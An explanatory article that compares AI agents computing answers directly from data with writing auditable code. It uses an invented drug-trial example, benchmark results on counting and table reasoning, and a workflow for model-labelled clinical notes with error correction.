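# When an AI agent should compute an answer itself and when it should write auditable code

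## Two ways an AI agent can get a number from data

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools, for instance to open a file or run a program. When a scientist asks an agent for a number from a dataset, the agent can get it in two ways. On the direct route, the model reads the data and states the answer. On the code route, the model writes a program, and the agent runs it on the data and reports the output. Both routes may give the same number, but they differ in how mistakes arise and in what another person can use to check the result.

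Take an invented clinical trial with 120 patients, half of them on a drug and half on a placebo. The spreadsheet has one row per patient, with a patient number, the arm of the trial, and a "yes" or "no" for whether the patient responded to treatment. Twelve of the response cells are blank because those patients dropped out. The trial's protocol, the plan that the investigators fixed in advance, counts a dropout as a non-responder. Someone who tallied the rows by hand would find this:

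| Arm | Yes | No | Blank | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 27 | 23 | 10 | 60 |
| Placebo | 18 | 40 | 2 | 60 |

The response rates are therefore 27/60, or 45%, and 18/60, or 30%. The difference is 15 percentage points.

An investigator gives the agent the spreadsheet and the protocol and asks for that difference. On the direct route, the model receives all 120 rows as text and replies that the drug arm did better by 15 percentage points. It may write out some counts along the way. To check the reply, the investigator has to count the rows herself, and if her total differs, she can't tell from the reply which row the model missed.

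On the code route the agent writes something like this:

```python
import pandas as pd

trial = pd.read_csv("trial.csv")
trial["responded"] = trial["response"] == "yes"
rates = trial.groupby("arm")["responded"].mean()
print(round(rates["drug"] - rates["placebo"], 3))
```

The program prints 0.15. One line marks a patient as a responder only if the cell contains "yes", so a blank counts as a non-response, as the protocol requires. The next line calculates the proportion of responders in each arm. The investigator has the program and its output as well as the reply. She can run the program again, and even if she knows little Python, she can find the line that handles blanks and check it against the protocol.

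In data analysis, an agent is on the code route only if the program itself reads the data. If the model reads the 120 rows, counts 27 and 18 itself, and then runs the single line `print(27/60 - 18/60)`, the computer has done the division, but the counting took place on the direct route. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difference in a puzzle where the player must combine given numbers to make 24. GPT-3.5 wrote a program that searched through the combinations. In the failed attempt that the paper compares with this, GPT-4o mini guessed an expression and used code only to evaluate it.

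An agent can also combine the two methods. If the trial had recorded each patient's response as a paragraph of clinician's notes, a program could not identify responders by simply checking for "yes". The model could instead read each note, save its judgement for each patient in a new column, and have a program count the responders.

### What the model does and what the software around it does

A language model takes text as input and generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It generates each token from its context, which consists of the instructions, the question, any data, and whatever the model has written so far. The context has a maximum length in tokens, so it can easily hold a table of 120 short rows but not one with many millions of rows.

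On the direct route, the model works only from its context. If the figure 27 appears in its reply, the model produced it the same way it produces any other word. *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the chatbot's first tools, says that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text."

So a model cannot run its own program either. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement that gets round this. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, other software carries the request out, and the result goes back into the conversation. For code, the software that does the executing is an interpreter, usually one for the programming language Python. The software that passes data to the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results is the harness. In the trial, the exchange might go as follows:

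1. The harness sends the model the question, the protocol and a list of the tools it may call.
2. The model asks to see the first few rows of the file, and the harness adds them to the context.
3. The model writes the program, the interpreter runs it, and the harness adds the output, or the error message, to the context.
4. The model either writes another program or gives its answer.

Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) describe this loop formally in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*. At each turn, the text and code the model writes depend on the problem and on all the text, code and output from earlier turns. In the trial, this means the model can repair a program that crashed, since the error message is now in its context. The model also writes the final reply, so even on the code route it has to reproduce the number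 0.15 from the program's output in the sentence the investigator reads.

The vocabulary for agents is still changing, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes terms that blur, change names and disappear within months. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, and says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. The harness matters here because it largely determines what remains after a run. With Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, for example, the response contains the commands Claude ran, interleaved with their results, and the user can download files the code saved. If a harness showed the user only the closing sentence, an answer computed with code would look exactly like one the model gave directly.

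### How agents came to write code

The code route began as a way to fix bad arithmetic. By 2022, language models could often break a word problem into sensible steps but still get the arithmetic wrong. *PAL* (program-aided language models), by Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), had the model turn the problem into a program, which a Python interpreter then ran. The prompt gave the model a few worked examples to imitate. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the steps in words appear beside the lines `tennis_balls = 5`, `bought_balls = 2 * 3` and `answer = tennis_balls + bought_balls`. The examples left out the final answers because the interpreter would compute them.

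Writing programs instead of reasoning in words improved accuracy modestly on ordinary problems and greatly on problems with large numbers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, OpenAI's Codex model solved 19.7% when it answered directly, 65.6% when it first reasoned in words, and 72.0% when it wrote programs. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 5.0% for direct answers and to under 25% for reasoning in words, while programs still solved 61.2%. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the model's reasoning in words was nearly identical for the easy and hard versions of a question, so the large numbers had caused errors in its arithmetic rather than in its plan.

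*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) presented the same idea that month, with a simple argument for it. If a model gets each addition right nine times in ten, the chance that it gets fifty in a row right is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one percent. A program expresses the fifty additions as a loop of a few lines, and the interpreter's accuracy does not fall as the loop gets longer. Tallying the rows of a trial also requires many correct steps in a row, though a current model makes errors far less often than one time in ten.

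They also found that descriptive variable names, which help people review a program, helped the model too. When they replaced these names with a, b and c, the model's score on GSM8K dropped from 71.6% to 60.2%.

Models still made errors when they wrote programs, however, and running the code does not correct a value taken from the wrong cell of a table. Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers to numerical questions about financial tables and text. In 47% of them the model had assigned the wrong values to its variables, in 33% the logic of the calculation was wrong, and in another 15% both were wrong.

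In both studies the program usually ran once, at the end, except when its output needed further work. In one example, the program found that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, and the model then had to convert this into a time of day. Built-in interpreters made such back-and-forth routine. In March 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a code interpreter, a Python session that lasted as long as the conversation and had no internet access. OpenAI named data analysis among its main uses and compared the tool to "a very eager junior programmer". At first only a small group could try it. Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, 'Your Personal Data Analyst'* (2023) reported its release to paying subscribers that July. Other companies followed. In September 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noted that ordinary users of Claude could now have it run code on Anthropic's servers.

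In 2026, agents routinely write and run code. According to Anthropic, Claude runs code for requests such as data analysis and file parsing, and answers simple arithmetic directly. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes an agent that receives a published study's dataset and one of its statistical claims, and must write and run code to reproduce the claim. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Argonne National Laboratory's X-ray source that turns plain-language requests into validated scripts for reconstructing images. But the model still decides when to write code, so a user who does not ask for a program may not get one.

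### Reliability, reproducibility and reviewability

The two routes can be compared by three standards. An analysis is reliable if its answer is right, reproducible if repeating it gives the same answer, and reviewable if another person can find out how the answer was produced.

Reliability in this sense is narrower than in some of the literature on agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow the word from safety engineering and divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, all of which they measure separately from accuracy. Their score for consistent outcomes, for example, is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task. An agent that is always right scores 1, one that is right half the time scores 0, and one that is always wrong also scores 1. This is a sensible measure of whether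 an agent's behaviour is steady, but an investigator who wants the response rate also needs accuracy, which is what "reliable" refers to here.

Reproducibility needs a little care because an agent offers two ways of doing something again. One is re-execution: the investigator runs the saved program on the same file, and with the same software it prints 0.15 each time. The other is to put the question to the agent afresh. A fresh request may produce a different program, with a different treatment of the blanks, and Anthropic notes that model outputs vary from run to run. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed on three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) takes up this second kind of repetition, with 480 attempts at a realistic data analysis to see whether one prompt leads to substantially different conclusions. The direct route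 offers only the second kind, since there is no program to keep. (Whether the drug would do as well in a new trial is a separate matter, which scientists call replication.)

How well a person can review a run depends on what records it left and whether the person can follow them. Du and colleagues recommend that the harness log every tool call, with its arguments and return value, in a searchable form. *LEDGER* (2026) also links the pieces of an analysis. In its example, an agent analyses hourly air-quality readings, and a reviewer can trace a finding in the report back through a plot and several tables to the source data. A table of missing values appears beside the results. In the drug trial, a table like that would point the reviewer to the twelve blank cells.

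An answer that meets one of these standards often meets the others, but the trial shows that it doesn't have to. The direct reply of 15 percentage points was right, and so it was reliable, but nobody could have known this from the reply. If the model had miscounted and written 13, the sentence would have looked just as good. To check it, the investigator would have had to do the count herself, and then she would no longer have needed the agent. A run can also be reviewable without being reproducible. If a colleague overwrites the data file, a reader can still see from the log how the number arose, but no one can produce it again.

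The opposite failure takes a change to one line of the program:

```python
trial["responded"] = trial["response"].map({"yes": 1, "no": 0})
```

This harmless-looking step turns words into numbers but leaves the blank cells blank, and the averaging function skips them. The drug arm's rate becomes 27/50, or 54%, and the placebo arm's becomes 18/58, or 31%. The program prints 0.23 without an error message every time it runs. The drug's advantage now appears to be one and a half times its true size, because more patients dropped out of the drug arm than the placebo arm.

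*Beyond Execution* (2026) uses the term "methodological hallucinations" for such cases, in which the code runs and the figures look plausible but the analysis breaks a rule that the researchers had set beforehand. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) makes the same point about physics, where a program must also carry out the analysis that the physicist intended. In the trial, a reviewer can find the mistake by reading the program alongside the protocol, which records the intended analysis. A reviewer who only reruns the program will get 0.23 again and may well take that as confirmation.

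## Choosing by the size of the data and the kind of calculation

The drug trial has only 120 short rows, so a current model would probably find the 15 percentage points whether it computed the answer itself or wrote code. With a thousand rows, computing the answer itself becomes much riskier, and with many millions it is impossible. The kind of calculation also matters, because a model that can reliably look up one patient's response may still miscount the responses of all the patients.

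### How small error rates add up

To count responders directly, the model has to find each row, read the arm and the response, and keep running totals in the text it writes. Suppose patient 57 took the drug and responded. The model must raise the drug arm's count from 13 to 14, leave the placebo count unchanged and go on to patient 58. If it makes a mistake there, every later total will be off by one. An interpreter running a program goes through the same steps without making such mistakes.

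If the model handles each row correctly with probability *p*, and errors on different rows are independent, it gets through *n* rows without an error with probability *p* to the power of *n*. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* used the same calculation for fifty additions. For a table it gives these chances of an error-free count:

| Accuracy per row | 120 rows | 1,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
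| 99.9% | 89% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that is right 999 times in a thousand sounds dependable, yet it would miscount most tables of a thousand rows.

The error rate per row may also rise as the text gets longer. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) treats counting as *N* steps, each with a probability of failure that depends on the length of the context. If doubling a table from 1,000 to 2,000 rows also doubled the error rate from 0.01% to 0.02%, the chance of a clean count would fall from 90% to 67%. With a constant error rate, it would fall only to 82%. In the paper's experiments, language models had to count up to 20 target items in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Reasoning in writing before answering raised their accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, but accuracy still fell in the longer passages.

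Errors are often not independent. They may come in bursts, as when a model loses its place and skips ten rows. A model that averages one error per thousand rows, but always in bursts of ten, would get about 90% of thousand-row tables exactly right and the rest badly wrong. Errors can also cancel. If the model skips one responder in the drug arm and counts another twice, it still gets the correct count of 27.

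Other errors are systematic. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) gave seven chat models identical lists and asked for the number of items. Llama tended to undercount, while Qwen and the larger Gemma model often answered a nearby even number when the true number was odd. With errors like these, asking the same model five times and taking the most common answer may only confirm the mistake.

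A model may also estimate a count instead of going row by row. *OpenQlaw* (2026) describes an agent that analyses images of two-dimensional materials and reports how many flakes they contain. The agent's count matched a specialist vision model's list of flakes in only 6 of 60 trials, and 43% of its counts were multiples of five, which looks more like estimating than counting. Exact counts became much rarer beyond about 15 records. Putting the records into a tidier format raised the share of exact counts by only 2 percentage points. A version that took the count from the system's stored records raised it by a further 58 points and stayed exact at every size.

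So the table above shows roughly how quickly errors can become a problem, but it doesn't reliably predict how any particular model will do. It also applies only to questions that depend on every row. To find the oldest patient, a model needs to notice only one row, and misreading most of the others wouldn't change the answer.

### The same models with and without Python

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, compared the two routes on several sets of questions about data. In the direct condition, a model received the question and the files as text and had to answer without tools. In the other, the same model could run Python up to 30 times before it answered. Another language model then marked the answers. Five models went through both conditions, with these percentages correct:

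| Model | DABench, direct | DABench, Python | DSBench, direct | DSBench, Python | TableBench, direct | TableBench, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.58 | 89.49 | 30.67 | 53.07 | 74.04 | 74.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.30 | 86.77 | 25.77 | 44.79 | 72.61 | 62.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.46 | 80.93 | 14.72 | 44.48 | 66.63 | 67.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.57 | 84.82 | 29.75 | 56.44 | 69.98 | 67.34 |
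| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.46 | 83.66 | 26.69 | 47.24 | 69.38 | 63.52 |

DABench has 257 questions, each about one data file and typically asking for something like a group average. DSBench has 466 tasks with several related tables, often with hundreds of columns and tens of thousands of rows. Every model did far better with Python on both benchmarks. TableBench has about 700 questions about single small tables, and Claude Opus 4.5's scores with and without Python differed by only 0.36 points, or two or three questions.

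In the DABench and DSBench tests, according to the paper's appendix, the harness converted spreadsheets into text previews and cut them at 20,000 characters per file and 60,000 in total. The drug trial would need fewer than 2,000 characters, but a file with 20 columns of numbers could reach the per-file limit after about 150 rows. On large files, a model answering directly may have had only the top of the table, while a program could read all of it. Some of the 53-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5 on DABench may therefore reflect missing data rather than bad counting, but the scores don't show how much. A scientist who pastes a long file into a harness that cuts it has the same problem, and may not know that data is missing.

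The harness showed the agents with Python even less text, at most 1,200 characters of output from each program. That was enough for DABench because the program could read the whole file and the model needed only the result.

Python may have been less suitable for TableBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by about ten points when it got Python, with drops on every kind of question: from 87.50 to 72.92 on fact checking, from 85.39 to 72.07 on numerical reasoning, and from 53.64 to 43.01 on data analysis. A plausible explanation, which Jin and colleagues did not test, is that the model could have read a small table in full but now had to inspect it through short printouts and also write a correct program.

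Jin and colleagues also included 100 open-ended research tasks, for which a language model graded the reports out of five. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4.68 for content when it wrote directly and 3.67 with Python. They attribute the drop to the judge's preference for flowing prose. If they are right, such grades are a poor basis for choosing between the two methods when the numbers in the report matter.

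### Accuracy as the data gets longer

A fairer test of direct counting gives the model all the data and varies only the length. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) does this with ten collections of short texts, such as phone messages, news items and reviews. Each text belongs to a category, such as spam or not spam, and comes with a date and a user number. The model receives a long list of these texts and must answer questions such as which category is most common or how a user's messages divide between categories. At 57 tokens per phone message, 8,000 tokens hold about 130 messages and 128,000 tokens hold more than 2,100.

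GPT-5's score fell from 85.56 at 8,000 tokens to 76.12 at 32,000 and 46.36 at 128,000. Over the same range, the score of Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the test, fell from 90.94 to 62.42, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 74.43 to 48.02. The longest inputs fit in all three models' context windows. The scoring is also more lenient than a scientist would be, because a numerical answer off by one still earns 0.75 of a point and one off by five earns 0.24.

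To test whether the models were misjudging the texts, for instance by taking an advertisement for a friend's message, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to every text. Scores rose by 0.79 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the relevant lines and adding them up. Once the categories are in the file, a short program can do both without error.

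A higher reasoning setting did not solve the problem; it helped GPT-5 nano only up to about 64,000 tokens. Some models tried to label every line in writing and ran out of room. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, returned no answer to 45% of the questions at 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 often declined to answer, which is inconvenient but safer than giving a confident wrong count. At the same length, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, whereas GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right.

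Size can affect accuracy even in much smaller tables. Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning*, asked models about athletes' medals and ages, using small tables that averaged 54 words and large ones that averaged 349. On the direct route, the model received the table and some worked examples. On the code route, it received only the names and types of the columns and wrote a query in SQL, the standard database language. GPT-4o's direct accuracy fell from 71.11% on small tables to 46.84% on large ones, a gap of 24.27 points, which narrowed to 18.02 when it was asked to reason step by step. Gemini 1.5 Pro's direct gap was 21.16 points. With SQL, the gaps were between 1.06 and 6.09 points. These models date from 2024, and a current one should handle 349 words much better, but the comparison between the routes is still useful.

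Kulkarni and colleagues also changed some of the facts in the tables so that a model couldn't rely on what it remembered about famous athletes. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 69.90% to 48.50% when it answered directly with step-by-step reasoning, and from 65.22% to 60.94% when it wrote SQL with fixed examples in the prompt. A model that directly reads a corrected version of a well-known dataset may therefore report the old value.

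*TableReasoner* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same difference on DataBench, a collection of real tables. Accuracy fell sharply as tables grew when models answered directly, but held fairly steady when they used code. GPT-4o with code scored 85.44% on the full tables and 83.72% on a version that keeps only the first 20 rows of each table, so the extra rows did not lower its accuracy.

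### Lookups, sums and a rule for choosing

At a given table length, models lose more accuracy on some calculations than on others. In *TableRoute*, Wang, Gan and Qi (2026) sorted questions by the hardest operation each required and measured how well three models answered them by reading the whole table. Short tables had up to 2,048 tokens, and long ones had more than 6,144.

| What the question requires | Short tables | Long tables | Change in points |
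|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a neighbouring row | 76.3% | 69.1% | −7.2 |
| Picking out a column | 78.5% | 68.7% | −9.8 |
| Sorting | 78.1% | 64.8% | −13.3 |
| Filtering rows by a condition | 77.9% | 61.0% | −16.9 |
| Finding the top few | 79.3% | 61.2% | −18.1 |
| Aggregating, such as counting or adding up | 74.7% | 44.9% | −29.8 |
| Arithmetic on values | 88.9% | 52.6% | −36.3 |

The percentages fall most steeply for aggregation and arithmetic, which fits the compounding argument, at least for aggregation. The arithmetic row is less certain because it comes from only 102 questions across all lengths. The models tested, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, are well behind current ones, so the order of the rows is more useful than the percentages.

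Wang and colleagues used this pattern to build a system that selects one of three methods for each question. The model can read the full table, it can read a reduced table that contains only the relevant parts, or it can write a database query. The selection works as follows:

1. A model sees the question and a short profile of the table, with the column names, their types and a few sample rows. It lists the columns and conditions that the question refers to and the operations it needs. Software checks that the columns exist and that the conditions can run.
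2. If the whole table would not fit in the context, the system writes a query.
3. If the table fits, the system compares its length with a limit for that model and that kind of question. Below the limit, the model reads the full table.
4. Above the limit, the system reduces the table, and the model answers from what is left.

Wang and colleagues set the limits by testing each model on questions with known answers. They measured its accuracy on tables of up to 2,048 tokens and allowed a drop of ten points. They then grouped questions by table length, with at least 50 in each group, and calculated a cautious estimate of accuracy for each group (the bottom of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The limit lies just before the first group whose estimate is too low. For Llama 3.3 70B it was 4,352 tokens for lookups and filters, and 3,328 tokens for questions that involve sorting, counting or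 arithmetic. Calibrating all three models took 1,952 questions, about 10 million input tokens and 79 minutes, which a group setting up its own agent could easily manage.

On a set of mostly short tables, always reading the full table gave 75.2% accuracy, and always writing a program gave 64.6%. On mostly long tables, programs did better, with 59.5% against 41.0% for reading. TableRoute, which chooses between the two methods, reached 78.8% on the short set and 67.6% on the long one. Part of this gain came from the checked list of columns and conditions, which helps whichever method the system selects. Wang and colleagues also gave this list to a simpler router that chose by length alone, and it did almost as well. With GPT-5 mini, it scored 81.7% on the short set and 68.5% on the long one, against 82.5% and 69.6% for the full rule. A single length limit is therefore a reasonable place to start.

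Letting the model choose its method worked less well. On long tables, GPT-4o mini scored 60.4% this way, compared with 58.1% when it read every table in full. On tables too large for its context window, it scored 66.8%, below the 69.7% it got by always writing a query. Perfect choices would have scored 69.1% on the long tables and 77.6% on the ones too large for the context window.

For scientific work, the TableRoute rule has the model read tables directly too often. The rule aims for accuracy and low cost, and it uses a query only when a table does not fit in the model's context. It calculates some counts and averages in software and passes them to the model as hints, but the model still writes the answer. An investigator who wants a program that others can inspect would switch to code for counting and arithmetic at a much smaller table size than accuracy alone requires.

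### How far the crossover has moved by late 2026

The length at which code becomes more accurate depends on the model, and models have improved quickly. On Oolong, GPT-5 was almost as good at 16,000 tokens as at 8,000 but had clearly declined by 32,000. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) puts the start of the decline at about 40,000 tokens in a comparison with GPT-5.4, and still lists Oolong among the benchmarks that frontier models have not saturated. The TableRoute limits for GPT-4o mini and its contemporaries were about 4,100 to 4,600 tokens for lookups and filters, and shorter for sorting, counting and arithmetic. The comparison is rough because the tests and criteria differ, but it suggests that the length a model can read reliably grew about tenfold between those models and GPT-5.4, and it is presumably longer for newer models.

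By the compounding formula, a model with 99.9% accuracy per row has at least a 95% chance of an error-free count up to about 51 rows. Reducing the error rate tenfold extends this to about 510 rows, and another tenfold reduction extends it to about 5,100. Each improvement raises the number of rows at which code becomes the better choice, but a sensor log or genetic dataset with millions of rows still exceeds it.

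Models' context windows have grown faster than their ability to count within them. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) lists a window of a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, enough for perhaps 100,000 rows as short as those in the drug trial. But fitting more data in the window does not guarantee a better answer. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested agents that run a chemistry simulator and answer questions about its output. On 37 questions with long outputs, the harness raised the limit on how much output the model could see to five times its original size. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 59.5%, while its input grew from 155,000 to 410,000 tokens per question. GPT-5.2 also got worse, but GPT-5.1 got better. Given these mixed results and the small number of questions, the safest reading is that the extra text brought no consistent gain. *Why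 Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), which mainly studied Claude Opus 4.6 on a different task, concludes that placing tables with millions of rows in the context is likely infeasible as well as expensive.

Evaluators increasingly assume that models should use code to analyze data. *SleuthBench* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and three versions of GPT-5.6, among others, on datasets of 1,000 rows. It gave the models a Python tool instead of putting the table in the prompt, citing studies from 2024 as support for the claim that language models are unreliable even at looking up cells. The design is sensible, but it provides little evidence of how well the newest models would have read those 1,000 rows directly.

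Reliable counting on long inputs in one test does not mean every agent can do the same. The flake-counting agent in *OpenQlaw* had trouble after 15 records, far below 40,000 tokens. Anyone who plans to rely on direct counts should measure the crossover with their own model, harness and kind of data.

### The case for the direct route

When the table is small, answering directly is quick and uses few tokens. The model answers in one step, without waiting for a program to run, and perhaps fail and run again. The code-writing agent that Jin and colleagues trained took 56 seconds on average for a TableBench question. In the TableRoute experiments, reading the full table took about 1,200 tokens per question on the set of mostly short tables, while a system in which several agents explored the table with tools took 19,400. A single short program would use far fewer tokens than that system.

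The direct route stops saving tokens as tables grow, because the model has to process every row. A model that writes a program needs only a description of the columns, which is the same length for a hundred rows as for a million. Selecting the relevant parts of a table also saves tokens. *TableRouter* (2026), a different system from TableRoute, used prompts of about 900 to 1,600 tokens, compared with 20,000 to 24,000 for prompts containing a truncated table. It was also more accurate, but on tables with over 100,000 rows it answered only 47% to 61% of questions correctly, depending on the model.

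An agent can read small inputs directly without giving up accuracy. The TableBench results support this, as does *The Position Curse* (2026), which found that small Qwen3.5 models counted lists of up to 20 items with 96% accuracy at 4 billion parameters and 100% at 9 billion. In the medal study, GPT-4o scored about 74% on small tables with SQL and 76.49% with its best direct method. A person can also check a count of 20 rows by eye faster than they can read a program, so the lack of a script matters least for small inputs.

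Reading the data also gives the model the exact contents of the cells. If a clinic in the drug trial had typed "Yes" instead of "yes" for five of the 27 responders in the drug arm, the program would find only 22, and the drug's response rate would drop from 45% to 37%. A model that reads the rows would very likely treat the two spellings as the same. A program can go wrong whenever it relies on a false assumption about the values or about the table's schema, which is its layout, including column names and types.

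Wang and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers at each of three table sizes. For tables too large to read, 52% of the failures came from matching the question to the wrong column, value or condition, and another 41% came from faulty reductions or programs. Reading the table directly reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. On short tables, these mismatches made up 44% of failures, in a sample that included answers from full-table reading.

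Reading a table directly has the largest advantage over writing code when the information is in sentences. *Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) took tables with clean columns and rewrote some of the columns as free text. For example, separate columns for grade and standing might become one column of sentences that state both. Since the content stayed the same, any change in accuracy came from the format. Two systems that wrote SQL fell from about 69% on the clean tables to 39% and 24% on the rewritten ones. Three models that read the tables directly lost only 1 to 3 points, though they started lower, at 38% to 52%. Weaver, which uses SQL for some steps and a language model for others, fell from 62% to 58% and was the most accurate system on the rewritten tables.

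On tables of 100 rows or more, SQL lost its lead over direct reading when columns were rewritten as sentences, but direct reading did not become more accurate. On the clean tables, GPT-4o reading directly got 28.9% right and SQL got 62.9%. On the rewritten tables, GPT-4o got 27.1%, the more elaborate of the SQL systems got 25.0%, and Weaver got 35.4%.

Some data has no columns to query. Another part of Oolong contains questions about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, such as how many times the players rolled the dice. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool, the ability to run code, and up to five steps. On single transcripts, it scored 16 points lower than when it just read the text.

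## When the answer depends on reading and judgement

The game transcripts are hard for a program because players describe what they do in ordinary speech, and no list of words covers all the ways they describe it. Clinic notes are hard for the same reason. Suppose the drug trial also produced several hundred notes, and the investigator wants to know how many report a rash. A program can find the notes that contain the word "rash", but a person or a model has to read them to know whether the patient had one.

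### How keyword rules fail

The simplest program takes one line:

```python
notes["rash"] = notes["text"].str.contains("rash")
```

On five invented notes, it does badly:

| Note | Reports a rash? | Program's label |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of rash. Continue study drug. | No | Yes |
| Red, itchy patches on both arms since Tuesday. | Yes | No |
| Missed last visit after a car crash. | No | Yes |
| Told to call if a rash appears. | No | Yes |
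| No fever, but a rash on the chest. | Yes | Yes |

Matching whole words only would stop the search from finding "rash" in "crash". The investigator could also add a rule that ignores "rash" when "no" comes shortly before it, but that would correct the result for the first note and make the result for the last one wrong. *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, a project that labels chest X-rays from their accompanying text, used a similar rule that looked for words such as "no" and "without" in the 50 characters before each finding. It got 94 of 100 deliberately difficult sentences right. In the other six, a long clause pushed "no evidence of" out of range. *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* compared ways of handling negation in clinical text, and a language model that checked each match did better than a standard rule-based component.

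Keyword rules are still worth trying. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule with 779 terms to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. It detected whether a side effect was present about as well as some of the language models they tested, and better than a few. It could not grade the side effect's severity or identify whether the doctor attributed it to the drug.

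A keyword rule is even worse at deciding whether two descriptions mean the same thing or contradict each other, but agents sometimes use one anyway. *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find which user had the most contradictions among 1,772 pairs of sentences. The agent wrote a function that reported a contradiction whenever the second sentence contained "no", "not" or "never", looked at the results, and added patterns such as "only one". That rule would wrongly report a contradiction between "she stayed at home all week" and "she never left the house". Such a program runs without errors and gives the same count every time, but the count can still be wrong, so a reviewer who finds a list of keywords in an agent's code should ask whether the question required reading the text.

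Irregular tables also need judgement, but usually about the layout rather than every row. A laboratory's spreadsheet may have one heading over three columns, subtotals between patient rows, and asterisks on values that a footnote excludes. A model can look at the sheet once and write code that converts it to one row per patient, and a person can check a few rows against the original. If every hospital in a study uses a different layout, each sheet needs its own judgement.

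### One judgement per note, then a count in code

On the mixed route, the model reads and the program counts. For the rash question, it works as follows:

1. The investigator writes instructions that define a rash and settle the awkward cases, such as one that has healed or one that the patient had before the trial. She tries them on a few notes, revises them, and then leaves them fixed.
2. A program sends the model one note at a time, always with the same instructions. The model answers "yes" or "no" and copies out the phrase it relied on.
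3. The program saves a row for each note, with the note's number, the label, the phrase, the exact model version and the prompt.
4. A clinician labels a random sample of the notes without seeing the model's labels.
5. A second program compares the two sets of labels, counts the notes that the model flagged, and corrects the count for the model's errors.

Each call contains a single note, so the model never has to keep a running total, and the context stays short however many notes there are. A wrong label appears in a single row, which a reviewer can find and correct before rerunning the count. Rerunning the second program on the same saved labels always gives the same number.

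Gallifant and colleagues built a more elaborate version for six immune-related conditions. They revised their prompts using 26 notes and tested the system on 263 others. GPT-4.1 mini judged each note three times, and another model call settled disagreements. The system's F1 score was 0.92 for events current at the time of the note. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real events that the system finds, and a perfect score is 1. With a single judgement per note, the score fell to 0.78 and the cost fell from about two cents a note to one. The score for severity was lower, at 0.66.

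The system then scored 0.76 overall on 884 new notes over three months. That score isn't directly comparable with 0.92 because it also covers judgements about severity, cause and certainty. However, Gallifant and colleagues had expected some decline because the patients and the way doctors wrote had changed. An investigator should therefore measure the model's errors on notes from her own trial and not rely on published figures.

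Clinicians' labels are imperfect too. In a separate experiment, 17 research staff labelled notes with and without the system's help. Without help, they agreed poorly on current severity, scoring 0.22 and 0.51 on two sets of notes, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. With help, agreement rose to between 0.82 and 0.85, but their grades were not clearly more accurate. Some of the extra agreement may have come from everyone seeing the same suggestions, which is a good reason to hide the model's labels in step 4.

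### Correcting the count for the model's errors

Suppose the trial has 520 notes. The investigator sets aside 120 at random for the clinician, and the model flags 60 of the remaining 400, or 15%. The clinician finds a rash in 20 of the 120 notes. The model flagged 19 of those 20, so its sensitivity is 95%. It left 97 of the 100 notes without a rash unflagged, so its specificity is 97%.

The flagged notes are a mixture of real rashes that the model found and false alarms. If θ is the true rate, then

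flagged share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for labels from language models:

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

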